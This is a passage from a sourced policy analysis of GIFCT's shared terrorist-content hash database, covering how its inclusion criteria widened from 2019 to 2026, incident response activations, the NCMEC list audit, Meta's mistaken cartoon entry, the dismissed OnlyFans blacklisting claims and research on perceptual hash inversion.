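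Leaving the decision to each company reduced the risk that one company's mistake would spread to the others. This safeguard depends on having people to review the matches, which small companies often lack. Just Security's *GIFCT*, a 2020 article by Courtney Radsch of the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes a small company that said in 2019 it wanted a "plug-and-play" list because it could not moderate content itself. Such companies have the most use for a shared list but are the least able to check it, so in practice they would accept the contributors' judgement.

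The limit on scope was also weaker than it sounded, because the statement did not define "egregious" or provide for outside inspection of the entries. Radsch writes that the database at first covered only organisations on the UN sanctions list, a much clearer limit, but the joint statement did not promise this. Before the launch, she and others had warned the founding companies that they could later use the system for other purposes. She was told not to worry, because its uses would be extremely limited. The companies later widened the criteria. Farid, who had argued for such a database, wanted more openness about how items got into it and would have preferred a third party to set the definition.

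### From a database to an institution

A prototype was running by March 2017, and the database became operational that spring. On 26 June the four companies announced GIFCT to formalise their cooperation. In the founding statement, published by Microsoft (2017) among others, they promised to help smaller companies develop technology and processes to deal with terrorist content. They also planned to fund research and work with governments and civil society groups.

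The statement said that the scope of the work "will evolve over time" as terrorists changed their tactics. This flexibility was reasonable, but it also meant that GIFCT's scope had no fixed limit from the start. By December the database held more than 40,000 hashes, according to Silicon Republic's *EU tells tech firms extremist content must be dealt with faster*.

GIFCT's purpose had a public justification separate from the one for child protection, and critics had a chance to respond. But no court or parliament weighed their objections, whereas a judge had done so when the film studios asked to use Cleanfeed. EDRi complained that nobody had invited civil society to help plan the Joint Referral Platform. When EDRi requested documents, the Commission withheld a report on a visit to companies in California, arguing, among other things, that releasing plans too early could cause the work to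 collapse.

### Did threats of regulation cause it?

Citron uses "censorship creep" to mean the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals. She expects it where terms are vague, where companies apply their rules worldwide, and where outsiders can't see how companies apply those rules. European pressure matters elsewhere because a change in a company's terms of service affects users everywhere, while a national court can order a company to block material only for users in its own jurisdiction.

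She argues that the companies gave in because they feared European laws, and supports this by comparing the episode with earlier changes to their rules. They had banned hate speech largely to satisfy advertisers and advocacy groups, and each had chosen its own definition. Campaigners against intimate images posted without consent began pressing the platforms by 2011, but the major platforms overhauled their rules only after a public scandal in 2014. These campaigners could threaten only bad publicity. European governments could make hosting users' content prohibitively expensive, and some already banned hate speech and extremist expression.

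The timing supports much of this account. The Council of the EU's *EU Internet Forum* (2016), a note dated 8 November, lists the launch of the Joint Referral Platform as a planned result of a ministerial meeting on 8 December. The companies announced their database three days before that meeting and presented it there. The platform and the database had the same goal, so they were probably the same project. According to the note, several companies had tightened their terms and conditions since the Forum began, which fits Citron's claim about their global rules.

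The timing of GIFCT is even closer. On 23 June 2017, the European Council (2017), which brings together the leaders of the EU's member states, said it "expects industry to establish an Industry Forum" and that legislation would follow if necessary. The companies announced GIFCT three days later and cited the European Council's conclusions. They are unlikely to have planned it in three days, so the leaders may have been endorsing something already in preparation. Companies and governments clearly coordinated, but it is less clear who proposed what.

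Other parts of Citron's account are less convincing. She suggests that the companies timed the database announcement to soften a critical Commission report on hate speech, which came out the next day. The ministerial meeting is a better explanation, since officials had planned for it a month earlier. She also writes that the companies rejected the idea of a database and then reversed course within six months. But they were already discussing shared hashing in April 2016, two months before the Counter Extremism Project presented its tool. They objected to a list controlled by someone else, and they never accepted one.

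American pressure also played a part. Reuters mentions President Obama alongside European leaders as a source of pressure before the April call. Citron notes that the White House was not considering legal intervention, so its requests were less threatening. In its note, the Council asked whether member states saw "a pressing need for legislation", given how often companies complied. This suggests that no European law was imminent either, but it also shows why cooperation was a sensible way for companies to avoid one.

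European officials described the database in different ways. In December 2016, Commissioner Avramopoulos said that "we have established a new tool", working with the companies (Avramopoulos, 2016, *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the press conference*). Three months later he called it a voluntary industry initiative. The evidence fits a combination of the two. Government pressure best explains why competitors built a shared system and when they announced it, while the companies' own interests explain why they kept control of the entries.

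Citron was also right to be concerned about further expansion, at least of the method. In September 2017, only a few months after the database began running, the Commission published recommendations on all kinds of illegal online content. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission* summarises them as including a database of reappearing illegal content, open to all platforms, and automatic filters to stop people from uploading it again.

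## 2019 to 2026: how the terrorist-content database widened

During its first two years, GIFCT's database accepted an image or video only if an organisation on the UN sanctions list had produced it and a member company had removed it as terrorist content. GIFCT (2021) explained this rule in *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, a collection of papers on how to change it. One reason for caution was that a match could have consequences for the user who had posted or stored the file.

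Nearly all the entries therefore concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other groups on the UN list. The database left out attackers who acted alone and organisations that only national governments had banned. It also accepted only images and videos, not written documents, audio recordings or web addresses.

### Christchurch and attackers' own footage

On 15 March 2019, a far-right gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live. Copies spread across many platforms, but the UN list did not cover him. GIFCT announced a separate label for his material the same day. GIFCT said it made the exception because the video and his manifesto were spreading so fast and New Zealand's authorities had declared both illegal.

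In April, GIFCT turned the exception into a standing procedure called the Content Incident Protocol. Activating it required a "terrorist, violent extremist, or mass violence event" that someone had recorded or live-streamed. The footage had to show murder or attempted murder, and it had to be circulating on members' services, or so widely elsewhere that it seemed certain to reach them. Once the protocol was activated, members could add hashes of content produced by the attacker or an accomplice.

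The words "mass violence" removed the need for a terrorist motive, so the database could now include footage of violence that had nothing to do with terrorism. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists the attacks for which members could share hashes. They include attacks on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa. GIFCT mentions no ideology in its descriptions of the last two. This breadth is practical because a video can spread for hours before anyone knows why the attacker acted.

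The database still did not include footage filmed by bystanders or journalists. It also did not include the Christchurch manifesto, even though GIFCT had cited the manifesto's spread as a reason for the new label. Manifestos usually circulate as PDFs, which the database could not yet handle.

GIFCT later added a second type of activation, the Content Incident. GIFCT used it in June 2022, when two men in Udaipur, India, released a video of themselves killing a man, and again in 2024 after a hostage-taking in Volgograd, Russia. In both cases the attackers published recordings of the violence rather than streaming it live.

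### The fairness argument for widening

GIFCT said in 2021 that about 93% of the hashes still related to organisations on the UN list, even with the attack footage included. It had hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess how its work affected human rights. Many of the people the consultancy spoke to thought the database reflected a broader bias in counterterrorism, which paid far more attention to Islamist extremism than to white supremacism.

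GIFCT's executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, and his colleague Johannah Lowin illustrated the problem with three manifestos. Anders Breivik released his before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011. The Christchurch gunman cited Breivik as an inspiration in his own manifesto, and the man who killed 23 people at a shop in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto in his. None of the three qualified for the database, although Rasmussen and Lowin argued that they incited further attacks and in some cases gave practical instructions.

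This is a strong argument. A document that encourages people to kill is no less dangerous because the UN has not listed its author. A list drawn mainly from Islamist groups also directs nearly all the attention, and therefore most of the mistakes, towards people who post about those groups, including journalists, researchers and ordinary users discussing wars in Muslim countries. However, the argument sets no limit on expansion, because once a list-keeper agrees to treat similar material alike, every omitted group becomes a possible reason to widen the criteria again.

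GIFCT could widen the database in two ways: by adopting more lists of banned organisations, or by defining the behaviour and content that would make an item eligible. In February 2021, its staff interviewed every member about the choice (there were 17 members by that July). Many were wary of government lists because they worried about Western bias and pressure from undemocratic governments, some of which had listed activists, journalists or opposition parties as terrorists.

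Behaviour was also difficult to define. Erin Saltman and Tom Thorley, who ran GIFCT's programmes and technology, pointed out that bomb-making instructions also appear in lawful forums about hunting, military training and fireworks. They warned that such categories could cause "scope creep" beyond terrorism and violent extremism. Writing in the same collection, the academics Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole nevertheless preferred criteria that applied to any ideology and considered the content as well as who had produced it.

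GIFCT decided to add attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications, such as magazines that carry a group's logo. It also planned to add web addresses from the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism uses to alert companies to terrorist material. That platform covered the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, as well as far-right groups that Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand had designated as terrorist.

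Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, replied that the expansion made transparency more urgent. Her point is compatible with the fairness argument. A database can be biased because its criteria leave out far-right material or because members apply fair criteria unevenly, and outsiders can't detect uneven application without knowing what the database contains. The consultancy had likewise recommended that GIFCT accompany any expansion with adequate transparency and oversight.

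The change also made outside checks harder in one respect. Anyone can look up whether the UN has listed an organisation, but there is no equivalent public record for checking whether an unlisted group is violent and extremist enough to qualify.

Even so, the 2021 expansion was not function creep, if that means a change made without its own justification. GIFCT commissioned papers from outside experts, published objections alongside its reasons and announced what it would add. It prepared less for the Christchurch exception, announcing it on the day of the attack and developing the general procedure the following month.

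### What the criteria of December 2022 allow

GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) contains the criteria that followed from the review. An item can enter the database by any of three routes.

| Route | What qualifies | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| UN list | Content from terrorist organisations on the Security Council's sanctions list | Content from groups that only national governments have listed |
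| Incident | Content "created by a perpetrator or accomplice" of an attack for which GIFCT activates hash-sharing | Footage filmed by bystanders or journalists |
| Behaviour | Manifestos, branded publications and flagged web addresses that pass four tests | Content from state bodies, or from groups without a hate-based ideology |

Content must meet all four behavioural tests. Its producer must be "a non-governmental entity". It must carry a recognisable sign of an organisation or ideology, such as a logo, slogan or code. The group or movement behind it must have a "core hate-based ideology" directed at people because of a protected characteristic. The content must also call for violence by civilians or vigilantes to advance that ideology.

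These tests exclude any video from a national army, however brutal. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, nationality and disability, but not political opinion or occupation, so the tests would exclude a group that calls for attacks on politicians or police officers unless it also promoted hatred of a protected group. They would also normally exclude a drug gang's threats, and a false story about an election that did not call for violence.

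The 2022 criteria were narrower than the 2021 plan in one respect. GIFCT had said it would add the web addresses that Tech Against Terrorism flagged, but the criteria accept only those that also meet the other requirements. GIFCT worked with experts to select eligible manifestos and neo-Nazi publications, but it does not name the items or the experts in the criteria.

GIFCT describes the route through the UN list in two different ways. One requires an item to be associated with a listed organisation, while the other refers to content "produced by" one. A video that an admirer of the Islamic State edits at home could meet the first wording but not the second.

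GIFCT's later descriptions also allow a more generous reading. GIFCT (2025) described the criteria as having moved from a "narrow list-based focus" to a "more flexible, behavior-based framework", and called behaviour labels one of the "pathways for adding hashes". Under the 2022 text, however, a label such as "recruitment" does not by itself make an item eligible.

A working group led by START, an American terrorism research centre, reviewed the criteria in 2024. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the group proposed ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT intended to carry them out during 2025. But GIFCT's May 2026 annual report still linked to the December 2022 text.

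### How the contents changed

The criteria for inclusion in the database changed more than its contents did. By the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes but only 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item. Among these items, GIFCT counted about 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only about 200 texts from PDFs.

GIFCT added PDFs mainly to cover manifestos and branded publications, yet these texts make up about one in 2,000 items in the database. The true share could be higher, because members may also have hashed pages or covers as images. The published count includes no web addresses, four years after GIFCT said it would add them.

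The next table shows the main labels as shares of all entries. GIFCT's recent reports give behaviour shares only among hashes that have a behavioural label, so the 2024 and 2025 figures are adjusted for the 91% and 92% of hashes, respectively, that had one. The earlier figures come from the 2021 collection, where GIFCT dated them July 2021 but cited its July 2020 transparency report.

| | Given in 2021 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
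|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct items | 320,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 77% | 69% | 70% |
| Graphic violence | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Imminent credible threat | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Footage from specific attacks | 7% | 13% | 13% |

The share of attack footage roughly doubled, but glorification remained by far the largest category. The recent columns add up to more than 100% because a hash can have both a behavioural label and an incident label. The earlier shares may also be based on distinct items rather than hashes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

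GIFCT reported 38,000 more distinct items in 2024. The total stayed at about 408,000 in 2025, although the number of hashes rose by 123,500. Members sometimes remove entries, for example after a review or when they no longer keep the original file. Much of the growth in hashes may also have come from new versions of material already in the database.

Versions of attack footage can multiply quickly. By the end of 2025, the killing in Udaipur accounted for 119,764 hashes, more than any other incident. Christchurch accounted for 90,772, and the attack in Louisville for only three.

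It is hard to tell from the figures whether GIFCT reduced the bias it had set out to address, because the behavioural labels do not record ideology. The incident labels are a partial guide. Christchurch, Halle and a racist attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, together produced about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the total. Based on the published numbers, the emergency procedure of 2019 brought in much more far-right material than the PDFs that GIFCT added after its review.

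### Why "glorification" worried critics

In slides from 2021, the law scholar evelyn douek put glorification at 72% of the database's entries. GIFCT defined it as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". Deciding whether a speech condones an attack is much harder than recognising a video of an execution or a threat to bomb a particular building, especially for a reviewer who doesn't know the speaker's language or the conflict.

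"Condones" is the most troubling word in the definition. Reviewers could disagree about whether a politician condones a bombing by calling it wrong but an understandable response to an occupation. Such a remark may be offensive, but it is political speech and is lawful in many countries. The label covers around 70% of the database, so this uncertainty affects most entries.

However, the label's full name in 2021 also included the words "UN List", so praise for an attack qualified only if it was linked to a listed organisation. A typical entry could have been an official Islamic State video celebrating a bombing, which is much less controversial to include than an ordinary user's opinion. How well this answers the critics depends on whether members required the organisation to have produced the item or accepted a looser association.

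Members rarely comment on one another's labels. GIFCT reported that about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, and nearly all of it was positive. This is mildly reassuring about the hashes that members chose to comment on, but it isn't evidence about the other 98%.

### More incidents and new kinds of response

GIFCT also widened the system it uses when an attack is under way. By 2024 it had three types of response. Members could share hashes under two of them, the Content Incident and the Content Incident Protocol, while the third, the Incident, was for exchanging information. GIFCT then reviewed the system because of concerns about AI-generated content around attacks and about violence by people who had radicalised themselves or belonged to movements seeking social collapse.

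In September 2025, GIFCT introduced three new incident types. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material that attackers produce, and replaces the two procedures for sharing hashes. A Digital Footprint Incident applies when an attacker was notably active online but made no recordings or other media for the attack itself. An Incident Advisory is for events that are unclear or have no obvious end. According to GIFCT, its executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, told members that the revision was "expanding its scope to address a broader range of harms".

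The Digital Footprint Incident concerns a person's online activity rather than a particular image or video, which makes it a wider kind of cooperation than hash-sharing. It does not add that person's posts to the database. Members can contribute hashes only after a Perpetrator Content Incident, which requires a formal decision by GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of member companies.

The response to an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, shows how such an activation works. According to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026), the organisation was exchanging information with members before it activated the procedure at 8:46 a.m. US eastern time on 21 October. It alerted all members, the Malaysian government and its Independent Advisory Committee. Members then shared hashes of the attacker's images and videos, and each company searched its own service for the material.

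GIFCT ended the activation about 31 hours later, taking into account the time since the attack and how often people were still trying to upload new versions. By then, members had added about 826 visually distinct items. They could still add hashes afterward.

Such activations have become much more common. GIFCT activated the framework 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Its running list, *Incident Response Activity*, lists 19 activations between 22 June and 10 November 2026. GIFCT classed eight of these as Perpetrator Content Incidents, which meant members could add footage from eight attacks in less than five months, compared with 13 attacks between March 2019 and the end of 2025.

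The increase alone does not show that GIFCT lowered its threshold. There may have been more attacks, or more attackers may have filmed themselves. American incidents made up a large part of the earlier list, while the 2026 activations included incidents in the Philippines, South Africa, Romania and Mexico. Still, activations are now so frequent that the exception GIFCT made for one attack in 2019 has become a routine way for content to enter the database.

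### Did the "content cartels" forecast come true?

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), douek used the term for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. She expected the model to spread from child abuse images and terrorist content to influence operations (covert campaigns to manipulate public opinion), and then to other kinds of speech. She worried that a few companies would set the limits of speech for many services with little accountability, though she did not oppose all cooperation.

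The forecast was right about GIFCT's direction. Since 2020, its database has accepted new types of documents, as well as content from producers outside the UN list. GIFCT grew from four member companies at its founding to 39 by the end of 2025. It also appears to have gained a more direct role in the database. In its report on 2024, GIFCT said that only member companies had access. A year later, it included itself among those with access and said it could also create hashes.

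Intimate images now have a shared hash database too, but this is only weak evidence for douek's warning about where the model would lead. Such a database has a different justification from a list of political speech, because the person in the picture has been harmed and usually wants it removed.

Influence operations are the clearest example of content that the database did not expand to cover. GIFCT has not added them to its criteria, and the behavioural tests would exclude most of them because the content does not call for violence. Government campaigns would also be excluded because the producer must be non-governmental. Ofcom's 2022 count included no shared hash list for influence operations, although companies can exchange information about them in other ways.

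The technology's limits may explain the lack of a hash list for influence operations better than the companies' restraint does. These operations often use many accounts that post ordinary material and conceal who controls them. As with film clips, a match can't show why someone posted a picture, so listing a photograph of a protest would also catch sincere users. Accounts and networks are more suitable targets, so the lack of a list is only limited evidence about systems that block users instead of files.

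GIFCT's criteria still do not cover other kinds of speech, such as lawful misinformation and hate speech in general, despite pressure from within the organisation. In a letter published in GIFCT's report on 2024, Ghayda Hassan, who chaired its Independent Advisory Committee, warned about AI-generated "lawful but awful" content and listed hate speech, propaganda and misinformation as threats to social trust.

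Membership growth is weaker evidence of a cartel than it seems, because companies can join GIFCT without using its hash database, and they can leave. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names seven companies that joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox, Snap and the AI company Anthropic. None of the seven appears in GIFCT's list of members that use the database or are preparing to. X, formerly Twitter and a founding member, left GIFCT in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

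By November 2026, GIFCT had 44 member companies and had recorded its highest annual number of incident activations, according to GIFCT (2026). At its members' forum that month, the board chair, David Tessler of Meta, called harmful activity "increasingly hybridized", meaning it combines tactics and types of harm. He saw this as a reason for more cooperation between sectors.

GIFCT had already begun working on these overlaps. In 2025, GIFCT and a UN counter-terrorism body held an event on how extremists target children and young people. In autumn 2026, GIFCT and Meta organised one event in Mexico City and another alongside the UN General Assembly on the links between terrorism, violent extremism and crime. For 2026, GIFCT planned a group on sharing new kinds of signals, whose topics included audio, web addresses and "user journey mapping".

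These activities have widened GIFCT's interests but not its inclusion criteria. The harms may be connected, and investigators can miss the connections if each team looks only at its own subject. The connections could also be used to argue for new categories, much as the bias towards Islamist groups was in 2021. Under the December 2022 criteria, a criminal gang's execution video does not qualify merely because gangs and terrorists use similar methods. To include such videos as a category, GIFCT would have to amend the test for a hate-based ideology or find a way around it.

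## 2020 to 2026: errors, disputed entries and who may inspect the lists

GIFCT's written criteria would keep out a gang's execution video, but outsiders can't tell whether members apply them faithfully. Finding out would require an outside audit, in which someone who doesn't work for the list-keeper or its members inspects the entries themselves. Critics often say that shared lists hardly ever get such audits. This is true of GIFCT's database, but no longer of NCMEC's list of child abuse images, which an outside company checked file by file in 2023.

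### The audit of NCMEC's list

The company was Concentrix, which moderates content for large corporations. Concentrix (2024) described the work in a letter to NCMEC. It hired nine moderators, who worked at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December 2023. They put all 538,922 images and videos on the list through two separate reviews, judging whether each met the definition of child pornography in US federal law.

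They found 59 exceptions, or about one file in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the legal definition, and neither did five cartoons that showed the sexual exploitation of a child. Two videos were damaged and would not play, and the moderators could not tell whether the person in each of the last two files was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

This is a very low error rate, but it shows that careful checking before an image is listed does not catch everything. NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) says the organisation adds an image only after a triple review, so the fifty wrong entries had presumably passed all three stages.

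The speed of the audit is a reason for some caution, especially about borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely. The nine moderators spent 40% to 65% of their working time over eight weeks on nearly 1.08 million reviews. Assuming a forty-hour week, they had about four to six seconds per review, unless the software showed them several files at once. About 60% of the files were videos. A few seconds are usually enough to recognise the abuse of a small child, but not to judge whether a teenager in a long video is seventeen or eighteen.

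Concentrix was also less independent than an auditor appointed by a court or regulator would have been. NCMEC chose the company and trained the moderators to use its own review system. Concentrix donated the work, which NCMEC valued at $300,000, and NCMEC hoped the result would encourage more companies to use the list. But Concentrix says that NCMEC did not intervene once the audit had begun. Concentrix itemised the failures in its letter but did not report how often the two reviews of a file disagreed. This kind of audit also can't measure how often harmless uploads match a correct entry by accident.

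The audit covered hashes that NCMEC had created. Companies can also get the IWF's PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. The IWF says it has verified every hash it contributes, and stresses that it is independent of government and police. That independence is valuable, but it is not an outside check on the IWF's own decisions. Both NCMEC and Concentrix called the audit the first of its kind for any CSAM hash list. If so, the IWF's list had not had a comparable audit by April 2024.

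### Why GIFCT's database would be harder to audit

GIFCT's database has fewer distinct items than the nine Concentrix moderators reviewed, so size is not the main obstacle to auditing it. The two lists differ more in what an auditor would need to know and where the files are.

| | NCMEC's list | GIFCT's database |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 538,922 in 2023 | About 408,000 at the end of 2025 |
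| Test for each entry | Definition in US federal law | GIFCT's own criteria, with three routes |
| Who chose the entries | NCMEC | Many member companies |
| Who has the original files | NCMEC | The members that contributed the hashes |

Concentrix's moderators had to answer one question about each file and could usually do so by looking at the picture. An auditor of GIFCT's database would often need to know which group had made a video, whether the UN had listed that group, and what the speaker was saying in Arabic or Pashto. Even then, two careful auditors could disagree about many entries labelled as glorifying terrorist acts.

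The auditor would also have to obtain the files. NCMEC could show the moderators the pictures in its own office, but GIFCT's members share hashes but not the originals, and some no longer have the originals of items they contributed. GIFCT could make an audit possible by asking members to keep each original while its hash is in the database, although privacy laws might limit this.

A random sample would be enough for a useful first audit. If an inspector checked 2,000 items and found that 5% did not meet the criteria, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 6%. If the inspector found no errors, the true rate would very probably be below 0.15%. Concentrix's audit cost about 56 cents per file. Even if each GIFCT item cost a hundred times as much to judge, because it required an expert and a translator, checking the sample would cost about $111,000.

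### What GIFCT lets outsiders see

GIFCT publishes its criteria and the number of entries under each label, but only members can check whether a particular video is labelled correctly, and they rarely comment on one another's labels.

In 2021, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out an outside human rights assessment of GIFCT as an institution. GIFCT (2022) reported its progress on the recommendations, highlighting that it had published a human rights policy and that several of its working groups had included human rights questions in their work. These steps could improve future decisions, but they don't let outsiders check past ones.

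GIFCT also took over management and oversight of the database from its member companies. According to GIFCT's *About*, the founding companies had announced in September 2019 that it would become an independent non-profit with its own staff. The transfer to this staff was complete, according to the 2022 report. This was an improvement, because staff responsible for the whole database are more likely to notice when a member labels entries carelessly. But an Operating Board of member companies still sets GIFCT's strategic direction, so the transfer did not put the entries under outside control.

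In February 2022, BBC News reported that the database's entries were "not independently audited". GIFCT told the BBC that it was continuing to improve transparency and oversight, but it does not appear to have announced an outside inspection of the entries since. The working group that reviewed the database in 2024 proposed ways to make it more accurate, which is different from checking the entries members have already added.

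Others judge GIFCT's record more favourably. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, rights groups and academics, held a discussion of shared databases in October 2025. Its summary, *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), credits GIFCT and the Tech Coalition with assessing human rights risks, consulting civil society, and committing to regular reporting and independent oversight. Participants still wanted databases that outsiders could audit, reports that explain how operators handle errors and government requests, and a way for users to challenge wrongful removals.

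In the most recent change, GIFCT announced an Independent Advisory Council in November 2026. In its account of that month's members' forum, GIFCT describes this as a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model" for working with outsiders. The account does not mention any right to see entries or have them removed. Discord and Twitch also joined the Operating Board during 2026, and GIFCT planned another seat for an elected member. The board, which shares control of GIFCT among more companies than before, still consists of member companies.

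### One wrong entry at Meta

The best-documented error comes from a Media Matching Service bank, Meta's name for a list it keeps for its own services. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to rule on disputed content decisions, examined the error in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon resembling the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because it matched an entry in a bank for criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, even though Meta's procedure for such banks required two reviewers to agree.

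The same entry led Meta to remove copies posted by other users. Of these users, 215 appealed and 210 won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal because a reviewer decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against inciting violence.

Meta's system for catching this kind of mistake alerted the company's engineers to the number of removals and successful appeals. When the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the entry and removed it. It corrected the bank and restored the remaining posts only after that.

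The total number of removals is still secret. Meta gave the Board the figure but barred it from publishing it, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board called the mistake "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size. Without the total, outsiders can't tell what share of affected users appealed, or how many lost a post without contesting it.

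The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2022) told the Board that the bank was probably internal, though it was unclear whether Meta kept GIFCT's hashes separately. This case is therefore not evidence of an error in GIFCT's database, but the same mistake could be harder to detect on a shared list. All 215 appeals went to one company, and even that company failed to act on them. Spread evenly over ten services, they would have come to 21 or 22 each. A service that restored its own users' posts would not have corrected the mistake on the other services, and the list-keeper would have learned of it only if someone reported it.

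Meta accepted part of the Board's advice. It said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement for a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can recheck them. Some established banks already identified items with many appeals within 48 hours.

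Meta refused to publish error rates for each policy, arguing that the figures could mislead people because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier error. This is a fair point about interpreting the figures, but a weak reason for withholding them. In the Colombian case, neither an appeal nor an automatic alert corrected the entry, and published error rates could show whether such failures are common.

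### Footage that may be evidence

Removing content can also do harm when the entry is correct under the list's own rules. For example, a listed group's video of a killing can be evidence against the killers. The Global Network Initiative warns that removed content may be impossible to recover even when it has value as evidence. Shared matching increases this risk because it can also remove copies on other services that might otherwise have survived.

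It is unclear how much evidence shared lists have destroyed. A company may remove a video because of a shared hash, an entry in its own hash list, a classifier that recognises new material, a user's complaint or a government request, and the person who posted it may not be told why. A count of missing war videos therefore can't show that GIFCT's database was responsible. To measure the loss, companies would need to record which system led to each removal. They would also need to preserve the files, because a hash can't replace the original video in court.

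### The OnlyFans allegation

The most serious accusation about GIFCT's database is that someone used it to damage commercial rivals. In November 2021 FanCentro, an adult website, filed a lawsuit in Florida against the owner of its competitor OnlyFans and a company that receives OnlyFans's payments. It alleged that in 2018 a social media company had added performers' content to GIFCT's database on OnlyFans's instructions. The performers had promoted OnlyFans's competitors. FanCentro also alleged that OnlyFans's representatives might have bribed the social media company's employees.

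BBC News revealed the case in February 2022. OnlyFans said the claims had "no merit". Meta, which had received a demand for documents, said it had investigated and found no evidence that anyone had abused the database. GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for the theory.

Performers brought a similar case in California against Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, as *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers* reports. Judge William Alsup allowed it to proceed, partly because of documents that appeared to record payments to Meta employees. In July 2023 the performers withdrew their bribery allegations. Meta (2024) said in its request for judgment that neither the banks nor the witnesses had confirmed the payments.

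Meta's filing is one side's account, but it describes attempts to test the rest of the claim. A Meta employee searched the company's list of dangerous organisations and individuals for the performers who were suing, the rival websites and 50 randomly chosen accounts of other performers, and found none of them. Meta also argued that TikTok, which did not use GIFCT's database at the time, had restricted the plaintiffs' content too.

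The most direct test, hashing the performers' pictures and comparing them with the database, never took place. The performers' lawyers had told the court this would be simple. Meta later offered to do it and asked for the pictures, but the performers did not supply any.

In September 2024, Alsup ruled for Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans. He wrote that the performers had ample opportunity but "failed to find any proof". He said he had no choice but to grant judgment despite Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" (also quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Says 'No Choice' But To Grant Judgment To Meta*, 2024). The ruling did not decide FanCentro's separate case in Florida.

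There is therefore no good evidence that anyone misused GIFCT's database in this way. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the lack of evidence, because the performers did not take up the test most likely to support their claim. Still, Meta's list changes over time, and its employee could search only the version that existed on the day of each search, years after the alleged blacklisting. The company also searched documents for signs that anyone had nominated the performers or websites, and found none. A dated log of every addition and removal would have been more conclusive than these searches. An independent auditor could also have run the picture comparison, so the performers would not have had to rely on the company they were suing.

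### Can outsiders inspect a list without publishing it?

Defenders of closed lists usually argue that nobody can safely publish the entries. This is plainly true of child abuse images, since publishing them would repeat the crime and harm the victims again. A public archive of terrorist videos would help spread propaganda. Even publishing only the hashes would let people check in advance whether a service was likely to detect their files.

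Another reason to keep the lists secret is that perceptual hashes leak information about the original images. In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye found that a PhotoDNA hash could yield a thumbnail-quality version of the original, including rough body shapes and faces, although he chose his clearest examples by hand. He quotes Microsoft's contrary claim that nobody can use a PhotoDNA hash to recreate an image. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) also recovered rough shapes. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* reports that such reconstruction is feasible for four hash functions, including PDQ, on ordinary consumer hardware.

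Madden et al., in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash considerably more resistant to these attacks than earlier work had suggested. But even a blurred image reconstructed from a hash could harm someone whose intimate picture is on a list.

Deryck and colleagues also showed that someone can make an innocent-looking picture match the hash of a different image. An audit of the entries would not catch this, because the other image could be correctly listed. Services would still need people to check the matches.

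These risks are good reasons not to publish a list, but they don't rule out an inspection. NCMEC let nine people with background checks view its files in a secure office, and the public saw only the totals and the types of error. GIFCT could arrange something similar with its members.

The risks also don't justify keeping every policy and statistic secret. In the performers' case, Meta asked to seal parts of its court filing, including internal moderation policies and figures on what it blocked, arguing that publication would help malicious actors evade its systems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Rejects Meta's Attempt to Seal Various Information About Moderating Practices* (2024) reports that Alsup rejected these requests in December 2024. He found the arguments vague because Meta had not explained how the material would teach anyone to get around moderation. He let Meta withhold private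 information about third parties. The order did not concern hashes, which are more sensitive than policies and totals.

Another defence is that each GIFCT member decides what to remove. But small companies often can't review their matches closely, a problem the Global Network Initiative still saw in 2025. Large companies can automate the decision, as Meta did with its own bank in the Colombian case.

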